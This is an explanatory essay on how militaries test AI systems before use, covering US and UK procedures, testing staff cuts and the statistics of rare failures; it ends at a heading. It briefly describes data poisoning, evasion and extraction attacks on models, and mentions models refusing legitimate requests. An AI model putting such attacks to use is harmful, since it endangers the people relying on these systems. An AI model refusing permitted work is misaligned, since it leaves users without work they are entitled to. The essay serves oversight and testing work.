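# Testing military AI systems before deployment: what it shows and what it can miss

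## What test and evaluation is, and who does it

Test and evaluation means finding out how a military system behaves and judging whether that is good enough for use. Defence agencies have long done this with aircraft, missiles and radars, and they now do it with artificial intelligence (AI). A commander who receives an AI system may learn little more about its testing than that it passed. The commander needs to know what that result shows about how the system will behave in use, when the weather and operators may be different from those in the test and an enemy wants it to fail.

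The U.S. Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, had recorded 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) quote the department's promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for the project and ask how much confidence such testing can justify.

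### Testing, evaluation and the fielding decision

Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. The decision to field the system, or put it into use, depends on that judgement as well as on need, cost and time. Richard and colleagues point out that this decision typically rests with an authority outside the test organisation.

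Suppose a tool marks vehicles in drone images. It resembles the department's Maven, a project begun in 2017 that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, but the numbers here are invented. Testers run the tool on 2,000 images that contain 1,000 vehicles, and it marks 930 of the vehicles along with 60 rocks, sheds and shadows. Evaluators then compare these test data with criteria set beforehand, say at least 90% of vehicles found and at most five false marks per hundred images. The tool meets both. But it found only 58 of the 100 vehicles that stood in snow, so careful evaluators would report a pass overall and poor performance in snow.

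A general must now decide whether to field the tool, hold it back, or field it with an order not to rely on it in snow. Winter is six weeks away, retraining the tool would take five months, and the unit has too few analysts to look at every image. The test data alone is not enough to choose between these options. It also covers only one test article, meaning the exact version and configuration that the testers evaluated.

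Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its mission. The drone tool could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification said "vehicles", and the tool finds tractors as reliably as tanks. Analysts looking for armour would then get a screen full of farm vehicles, and the fault would lie in the specification. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) makes the same distinction in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, where it says operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, "not just whether it meets technical specifications".

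Official documents use the two words in a narrower sense. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's policy on operational testing, defines them only for models and simulations. It uses other terms for fitness in the field. "Operational effectiveness" is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in the conditions it will meet. "Operational suitability" covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training and the other things that determine whether troops can keep the system working. Because effectiveness is judged for the unit and the system together, an accurate tool that nobody in the unit trusts would score badly.

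### What there is to test

Testers can examine an AI product at three levels. The model is the trained AI itself, which in the drone tool receives an image and returns marks. An agent is a model with its tools, memory and the control loop that lets it take one step after another. The drone tool would be an agent if it could choose which camera feed to open, compare today's images with last week's and request a second flight over a suspicious barn. The deployed system is all the agents, software and people in use together, including the analyst who looks at the marks and the officer who acts on them.

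A good result at one level does not carry over to the next. Suppose a model gets a single step right 95% of the time. If its errors were independent and it never corrected any, an agent built on it would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Real agents sometimes catch their errors and sometimes build on them, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and only testing the agent would show which. Richard and colleagues point out that testers may have measured how much one output varies, but in a chain each output becomes the next input.

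The deployed system also includes the people who use it. Some behaviour appears only when the parts are combined, and investigators may be unable to trace it to any one component. Deployment also changes who makes which decisions. An analyst who used to look at every image may start looking only at those the model marks, so the model's misses matter more than they did in the test, even though the model is the same. The department's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), allows for this by dividing the work slightly differently. Its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists tests of the AI model, its integration with other systems, its use by people, and the whole system in representative missions against realistic adversaries.

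All of these tests matter more for AI than for ordinary software, because testers can also learn what ordinary software will do by reading its code. If a programmer has written a rule such as "mark any object longer than three metres and warmer than the ground", a reviewer can work out from it what the program will do with an image nobody has tried. A trained model contains no such rule. Its programmers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. Those numbers determine the model's output, but nobody can read through them and find an error such as mistaking a shed for a truck.

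Richard and colleagues note that even the developers of the most advanced models cannot interpret the models' internal mechanisms, so evaluators mostly watch what a model does with selected inputs. They cannot try every input, since even for grey images 100 pixels square, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to try, but a reviewer can reason from the code about the untried cases. With a model, testers have to infer its behaviour in those cases from the sample they tested, and this works only if they can bound the range of possible behaviour well enough. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the office that oversees developmental testing, calls comprehensive testing "challenging for many AI components".

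Testers therefore need to argue that results from a sample will hold in the field. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. It states what must hold for the system to be acceptable, what testers have observed, and why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in use. For the drone tool, the last part might be that the test images were taken with the same cameras, at the same heights and in the same seasons as the mission images will be. Richard and colleagues think this last part is the weakest for agents, since a test can satisfy every procedural requirement without anyone examining whether its results support the claim.

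### Who tests

Several US bodies share the work of test and evaluation. The program office runs the purchase of a system and helps plan its tests. The program manager, who heads the office, is accountable for the system's cost, schedule and performance.

Developmental testing takes place while a system is being built, to find faults and check the system against its specification. Contractors and government testers share the work. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing across the Department of Defense. That office also wrote the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

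In operational testing, typical military users use the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. Each service has an operational test agency that plans and runs these tests. The agency reports to the chief of its service, so it is outside the program office. These agencies include the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and a Marine Corps counterpart, according to the organisation chart in Schmidt's *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies*. According to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary of the law, contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and tests based only on computer models or simulations do not count as operational testing.

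The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, an abbreviation also used for the director's office) oversees the agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's consent. The services run the tests, while DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programs, monitors the tests, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

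The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI and works with the developmental and operational testing offices on common tools. It reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the department reassigned it to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

### Why Congress made operational testing independent

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after years of complaints that the people buying weapons had too much say over the tests. *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (Conahan, 1983), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee that June, gave examples. In 1982 the Navy's own operational testers found that the F/A-18 fighter lacked range in the attack role and recommended against approving it for service. The Navy recommended full production that December because it believed it had corrected the problems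 or would correct them. New avionics for the B-52 bomber were approved for production in July 1979, eleven months before operational testing began. When testing began, the Air Force had only a few of the devices it needed to imitate enemy radars and jammers. The test manager could not be confident that the avionics would counter the threat, but the Air Force deployed them anyway. Army testers found that the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was susceptible to electronic noise, but the data sheet sent to Congress omitted this.

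Better test technique would have helped with the B-52, but not with the F/A-18 or the Sergeant York, where testers had found the problem and other people overruled or omitted the finding. A program manager answers for cost and schedule, and a bad test result threatens both, so a manager who controls the test has a motive to make it easy or describe it favorably. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) traces the 1983 law to reports of such conflicts of interest, which had led to inadequate testing and to new systems that performed poorly in the field. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

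DOT&E's independent oversight seems to have improved the tests. GAO's 1997 report examined 13 weapon systems and concluded that this oversight made realistic and thorough testing more likely. For the Longbow version of the Apache helicopter, DOT&E insisted that a company flying the older model take part in the same exercises. Without that comparison, the Army could not have shown that the older aircraft hit its own side 34 times and the new one never did. Service officials often thought the extra tests were a waste of time and money. GAO also said that DOT&E could not ensure that only systems with proven effectiveness went into full production, or that fielded systems would accomplish their missions.

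The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The staffing tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight, and the remaining staff told its auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Congress responded to the cuts in December 2025 by requiring the department to request enough money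 for the office to do its job. In August 2026, Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* reported that DOT&E had taken all its public reports off its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the tests found.

### Unknown faults, known limits and design choices

A deficiency is any way a system fails to do what its users need, whether by accident or by design. Different kinds of deficiency call for different remedies.

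An unknown accidental fault is one that nobody intended or has noticed. For example, the drone tool might miss vehicles under camouflage nets because its training images contained no nets. Much of testing is a search for such faults. GAO observes that they are often found late in development and disrupt schedules based on optimistic assumptions about the tests.

A known limit is a shortfall that a builder or tester has found and recorded, like the tool's trouble with snow. Users can plan around it if somebody tells them. DOT&E pressed for tests of mass parachute drops from C-17 transport aircraft in close formation. The tests confirmed limitations, and GAO noted in 1997 that the Army had still not approved such drops. The Army's testers also knew about the Sergeant York's trouble with electronic noise, but a member of Congress who relied on the data sheet would not have known.

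A deliberate design choice is a property that a vendor intentionally gives its product, disclosed or not. The vendor of the drone tool might train it to leave ambulances unmarked, or to refuse images of a certain region. The tool would then work as the vendor intended, so verification against the vendor's own specification would find nothing wrong. Whether the property counts as a deficiency depends on what the military needs the tool to do. The department took a general position in its January 2026 AI strategy, which, by GAO's account, calls for models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Two US court cases that year, over the AI model Claude and its maker Anthropic, centered on the fear of such choices. Because someone at the vendor knows about a deliberate choice, unlike an undiscovered fault, the military can ask about it or address it in a contract as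 well as test for it.

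## The tests a system passes before it is used

If the Defense Department bought the vehicle-marking tool through an ordinary weapons program, the tool would go through about six stages. Testers would examine the model alone, then the model running inside the drone's equipment, then analysts working with it. Security specialists would attack the tool, typical users would try it in a realistic mission, and an official would decide whether to field it. The stages overlap, and developers go back to the first one when they retrain the model.

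The main rulebook is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's February 2025 guidebook gives government teams non-binding advice on the developmental tests that come earlier. The tests follow the order of the CDAO's four categories, which are model, integration, human users and mission. These documents predate the department's 2026 push for speed but still appear to apply. In March 2026, according to GAO, the department was only planning to revise its policies on testing weapon systems. In August, Senator Warren's office complained in a letter that the department had acted on none of the 13 recommendations in GAO's earlier report on those policies.

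### The model alone

Developers train the tool on one set of images and tune it on another from the same source. They share a third set with government testers so that both sides measure the trained model in the same way. Testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which the manual calls the independent test dataset. It has no images in common with the other sets. It should include conditions that the training images lacked and allow for some spurious or faulty inputs. Testers withhold these images because developers who saw them could, even unintentionally, adjust the tool to do well on them without improving its performance on anything else.

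The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as the basic measures. In the invented test described earlier, the tool marked 930 of 1,000 vehicles, so its recall was 93%. It also made 60 marks on rocks, sheds and shadows, so its precision (the share of its 990 marks that were right) was about 94%. Accuracy, the share of all its judgements that were correct, is easy to misread when vehicles are rare. If only one map square in a hundred contains a vehicle, a tool that judges every square to be empty is 99% accurate but finds no vehicles.

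The manual sets no pass mark for any of these measures. Developers repeat the training until the model reaches the figures in the program's requirements, so the people who wrote the requirements have already decided how many missed tanks are acceptable. The guidebook advises involving testers while officials are still drafting the requirements. Testers can't measure whether a tool meets a requirement to "detect vehicles reliably," and the contractor may have already built the tool to that requirement before anyone objects.

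Testers must also show that their images were varied enough. The manual suggests measuring how far the test images differ from the training images, and checking whether the test set includes the combinations of features that occur in the field. A thousand images taken in snow and a thousand taken at dusk may include none taken in snow at dusk. The manual's remedies include combinatorial testing, in which testers work systematically through the interactions between conditions.

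Testing every combination of four seasons, three times of day, three altitudes, five kinds of terrain and ten kinds of vehicle would take 1,800 cases. About fifty well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, but they may miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine. Testers can also run two similar tools on the same images and investigate every disagreement (differential testing), or feed the tool random and unexpected inputs to see what breaks (fuzz testing).

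The contractor usually does the first round of this work, and government developmental testers check it. To check it properly, they need the training data, the trained model and its technical specifications as well as the finished tool. The manual makes the program manager responsible for getting them these materials, and it tells test organisations to help write that access into the contract. It also warns that two training runs on the same images can produce different models, so if a contractor retrains the tool the week before delivery, the delivered version is untested.

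### The model in the drone, and the analyst at the screen

A model that passes on a server may do worse on a drone. Engineers often shrink a model to fit a small processor, and the manual tells testers to consider how such compression or conversion affects performance. So testers load the tool onto the hardware it will use, connect it to the real cameras and data links, and run it again. They check whether the marks still land on the right objects, how long they take to reach the screen, and what happens when the link drops out for ten seconds. The manual also requires them to evaluate the consequences of an error. A false mark wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time, but it could get a farmer killed if the software passes marks straight to a list of targets.

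Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to stage. For these, testers combine real equipment with simulators and computer-generated forces, which the manual calls a live, virtual and constructive environment. Someone must also check the simulation, especially how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings. If the simulated snow is cleaner than real snow, the tool could pass in the simulator and fail in real snow.

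Passing at this stage means the assembled system meets its specification. Contractors and government developmental testers again run the tests. The office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for some of the largest programs. For other programs it oversees, the office gives the decision-maker its own analysis of the test data.

Tests with people begin during development and continue into the operational test. The manual lists what the testers should find out: whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time, and whether the instructions are adequate. The list also includes whether users can still follow the system when conditions move outside the range it was built for. The guidebook uses the term "calibrated trust" for trusting the tool about as much as its performance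 justifies.

For the drone tool, testers might ask a dozen analysts to search some images with its help and others without. They could include images they know the tool gets wrong and count how often the analysts catch the failure. An analyst who finds 97 of 100 vehicles alone but 94 with the tool has stopped looking properly. The manual gives no figures for how much trust is enough or too much, so the program has to set its own, and it could easily settle for a questionnaire asking whether the analysts liked the tool.

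### Attacks and authorisation

In one kind of security test, testers attack the AI itself. The manual requires survivability tests of AI systems to include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to build or test the model, and evasion, in which an enemy fools the finished model, for example by putting a patterned net over a truck. Testers must also try interrogation (querying the system to learn about it) and the extraction of information. The manual instructs testers to consider a larger "attack surface" (the places where an enemy can get at a system) than they would for conventional equipment, partly because a conventional radar, for example, has no training data to poison.

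The other examination covers network security. Before software can run on a military network, a senior official must grant it an authority to operate (ATO). Security staff gather evidence about the software's flaws, its access controls and the computers that host it, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable on that network. A commander can conclude from an ATO that someone has examined the tool's defences against intruders, but other tests must establish how well it does its job, such as finding a truck in snow. People who hear that a system is "approved" do not always know which kind of approval it has.

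### The operational test and the decision

In the operational test, the service's test agency uses images it has withheld from the developers. Ordinary analysts operate the system while other people play the enemy. The program manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data. DOT&E approves the test plan if the program is on its oversight list. The amount of testing depends on risk, so a tool that sorts training photographs would need less than one that sends data to a missile battery.

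The manual adds considerations specific to AI to the usual judgements of effectiveness and suitability, and no single score decides this test. The additions include the department's five ethical principles, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the easiest to test directly, because it means that operators can disengage or deactivate a system that does something unintended. A tester can make the tool malfunction and time how long the operator takes to switch it off.

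After the agency reports, the decision authority can accept a poor result or limit how the unit may use the tool. Under the manual, there should be a plan to monitor the tool once it is in use, with automated alerts and a way to return to an earlier version, so the authority can field a tool with known weaknesses and watch them.

The drone tool only draws marks for an analyst. If it guided a munition that selected and attacked vehicles without further human action, Directive 3000.09, the department's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, would also require senior officials to review the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. These officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would want evidence that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the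 weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

The directive exempts some weapons from these reviews, including certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. In June 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that it expected the Pentagon to update the directive soon, perhaps radically.

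### Models bought off the shelf

Far more people in the department use AI that arrived by another route, the GenAI.mil platform, which gives more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On August 31, 2026, the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok. It had also planned to add Claude until its dispute with Anthropic.

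On this route, the vendor already has a product, and the main hurdle is security. The department does not start by writing requirements for a new system and testing whether a contractor has met them. It sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three models on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5. This is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT's clearance took months of security testing.

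The impact level concerns where the data goes and who can access it, not how often a model invents a regulation, drops a paragraph from a summary or refuses a legitimate request. The department has announced the clearances and described the intended uses, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Much less is public about how anyone tested the models' behaviour on those tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the tests were, or whether there were any.

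The procedures for weapons programs do not fill this gap. *DoD Manual 5000.101* excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text and images and has the most users, until the Department of Defense has more mature ways of testing it. The February 2025 guidebook also leaves generative AI to future editions, though both documents cover tools that mark vehicles at length.

The omission reflects a technical difficulty. Testers of the drone tool can count missed vehicles because they know where the vehicles were. But when a staff officer asks a chatbot to summarise forty pages on fuel supplies, whether the summary leaves out something important depends on what the officer will use it for. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that earlier military AI did one task and stayed fixed, while generative models do many tasks and keep changing. A single list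 of test cases is therefore no longer enough.

Access to the workings of commercial models is also harder to get. A program manager who commissions a tool can negotiate for its training data, but a vendor with millions of other customers has little reason to disclose how its product works. An Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the blog Bot Mutiny's account of the October audit.

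This may be tolerable for an office assistant, since the person who asked for a travel form can see whether the model filled it in correctly. The stakes are higher on the networks that carry the department's most secret work. On May 1, 2026, the department raised the number of AI vendors authorised on those networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that it did not add evaluators, equipment or lawyers to match.

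The Army is trying to speed up security approval for all kinds of commercial software. Its Project Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026, and Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported that the most advanced AI models would soon help with the security testing. In November the Army said it planned to work with OpenAI on the project (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). AI models are good at finding flaws in code, so this could shorten a slow process without making it worse. But OpenAI also sells software to the department, so someone else should check for flaws its models miss. Faster security approval would still not settle how an AI model will behave.

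### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence puts more of the burden on the team that wants to use the AI. Joint Service Publication 936, its November 2024 policy on dependable AI, turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for project teams. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The policy covers a system's whole life, from planning to use and review, so testing is one source of evidence among several.

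A British team that wanted the drone tool would assess its ethical risks early, by asking who could be harmed if it marked a school bus or missed a rocket launcher. Riskier proposals go to more senior people for approval. Each major defence organisation names a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how its teams apply the policy. The American manual deals mainly with how to run the tests, and the CDAO covers ethics in separate guidance.

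British practice also relies heavily on the safety case, an assurance case in which a contractor must argue, with evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Test images from Salisbury Plain in June will not support a case for flying the tool in Norway in February, and a reviewer can see that gap in the evidence without rerunning any test. The weakness is that the people who write the case want the system approved. If the tool became part of a new weapon, lawyers would also have to review whether British forces could use it lawfully, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires.

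Britain has no close counterpart to DOT&E and its reports to Congress. Independent scrutiny comes from safety regulators, scientific advisers and reviewers inside the Ministry of Defence. A British minister may learn of the same problems as an American defense secretary would, but Parliament is less certain than Congress to be told about them.

### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

All these procedures need staff, and the United States has fewer people to carry them out than it had in early 2025. Counts of DOT&E's civilian posts before the cut differ. GAO's staffing table lists 89, Military Times reported 82, and the lawmakers' letter gives 126, also citing GAO. According to GAO's table, the land warfare team, which would probably oversee an Army version of the drone tool, went from 19 posts to 4 and had only 5 by January 2026.

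The remaining staff each handle more programs, some in fields they do not know, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the department's raw test data. The remaining staff could not access the central store of that data for about two months, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren.

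DOT&E's coverage is thinnest for the systems the department fields fastest. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a streamlined route for fielding new systems quickly. According to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch this route more closely, but by February 2026 the office had only 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier efforts on its list. GAO was concerned that the services might be using the route to avoid operational tests.

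The CDAO is also short of people. In October 2026, GAO described the job of its Responsible AI Division as building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and clearing away rules that slow adoption. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the audit, officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's reorganisation. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing.

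The department's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves less time for testing. Officials must arrange deliveries so that they can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and this will be a main criterion in future purchases, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy lists testing and security authorisation among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Most of the AI testing procedures described above are department policy, so on those terms the board could waive them, but not the operational tests that the law requires for major programs.

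The department's leaders argue that delay is dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers to data sharing, authorisation, testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The argument has some merit. While testers spend a year on the drone tool, analysts go on searching images by eye and missing vehicles, and nobody reports those misses. The model may also be obsolete by the time it passes. The department estimated that the cuts to DOT&E would save more than $300 million a year, though in August lawmakers were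 still asking who had produced that estimate.

Some critics accept much of this case. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials conceded that a smaller DOT&E could mean faster fielding, but they feared the loss of independent oversight. Kane and Chaudhry mainly object that the department removed old checks without building the capacity to evaluate what it now buys so quickly. They think haste may even slow adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model when no one has mapped its failures, and then work around it.

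A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars and again called for deploying new models within a month. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum made no office responsible for assurance and set aside no money for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that such a standard needs independent evaluators, agreed test methods and a dedicated test range.

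How much testing the department can safely skip depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would notice it. A clerk sees that a travel form is wrong and corrects it. But when the drone tool misses a vehicle, an analyst who looks only at the tool's marks won't notice, and the unit may not learn of the error until it encounters the vehicle. Fielding first and correcting later can work for either system if somebody keeps checking its output. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three of the officials who answered GAO's survey about ten AI uses in the department were unsure whether anyone would monitor the outputs continuously. Ten cases are too few to represent all 378, but the military's own components had reported on these ten.

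## How much a passed test proves

Fewer testers and shorter deadlines mean fewer trials, and the number of trials limits what a pass can prove. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

Dijkstra's example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There were about 18 million billion possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew which ones, so users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that convincingly showing a mechanism to be correct required using knowledge of how it was built. Nobody can yet read a large trained model as a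 programmer reads code, so its testers mostly have to rely on trying a sample of inputs, the method Dijkstra found unsatisfactory.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that his rule does not hold when there are few enough inputs to try them all. A tester can prove that a panel of eight on-off switches works by trying all 256 settings, provided the panel's response does not depend on earlier settings. There are far too many possible camera images and typed requests to test a system this way.

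### What a clean run rules out

Testing on a sample measures common errors well. The drone tool found 930 of 1,000 vehicles, and if those vehicles were a fair sample, the usual 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 91% to 95%. The result for snow is less precise because the test included only 100 vehicles in snow. The tool found 58 of them, which gives an interval from about 48% to 68%.

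Rare errors are harder to measure. Suppose the tool occasionally stalls and leaves an image unmarked, whatever the image contains. An analyst would assume that image showed empty countryside. Even if testers run the tool on 200 images with obvious vehicles and it never stalls, it might still stall in use.

Let p be the chance of a stall on any one image, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through one image without a stall is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

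(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this limit, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one stall. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. For 200 images it is 1.5%, or about one stall in 67 images.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures expected in 100,000 uses at that rate |
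|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 200 | 1.5% | about 1,490 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| about 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| about 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a brigade whose drones send 5,000 images a day should expect the system to leave about 100 images unmarked every 20 days. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and checking the results at two minutes per image would take 1,000 hours. If one of the 30,000 trials failed, they could show only that the rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000. They would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

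The 95% means that, over many tests of the same size, a limit calculated this way will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that this tool stalls on fewer than 1.5% of images, which would also depend on what people knew about the tool beforehand. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the figure of 2,995 trials for a detector of AI-written text, adds that testers must fix the number of trials in advance. A team that keeps testing until the results look good needs a different calculation.

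Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the 200 images are 20 successive frames from each of ten flights. If the tool handles the first frame correctly, it will probably handle the next 19 correctly too, so those frames add little evidence. A standard correction from survey sampling divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per flight and r is the correlation between results from the same flight. If r is 0.5, the 200 images count as about 19 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1.5% to about 15%. The limit is also higher for conditions that few of the images show. If only 20 of 200 independent images show night scenes, the limit for night flying is 14%.

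AI developers' own figures can be hard to use in this formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, and Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had up to thirty attempts, so neither count is a number of independent trials. A 0% reported without the number of trials is even harder to use, since it could mean none in ten or, after rounding, four in a thousand.

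### Behaviour that appears once in a million requests

A popular chatbot receives so many requests that even very rare behaviour will appear. Suppose a model does something harmful on one request in a million, at random, and testers send it 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. Their chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. For a 95% chance, they would need about 3 million prompts. If each of GenAI.mil's nearly 1.7 million users sent one request a day, the behaviour would appear more than once a day on average. Random sampling could be even less likely to find behaviour that depends on a particular trigger.

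Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift a person's beliefs. A clean run on AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is about 14 times as likely if a model produces harmful output on 1 in 200 test prompts as if it does so on 1 in 100. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same clean run lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

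Kaur, who works at a company laboratory, therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A few hundred prompts can provide good evidence about common harms. But for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds that the model has the higher rate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test prompt. A model that almost always refuses a request may still have a small probability of answering it. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated this probability for every prompt in a small test set, fitted a trend to the ten highest values, and extended it to the much larger number of prompts that a model would receive in use. In tests involving dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000,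 and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than no estimate. The researchers' forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send and that the trend continues beyond the ten points. Most of the experiments also used probabilities taken directly from the model, which a vendor may not let military testers see.

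### Flight software and driverless cars

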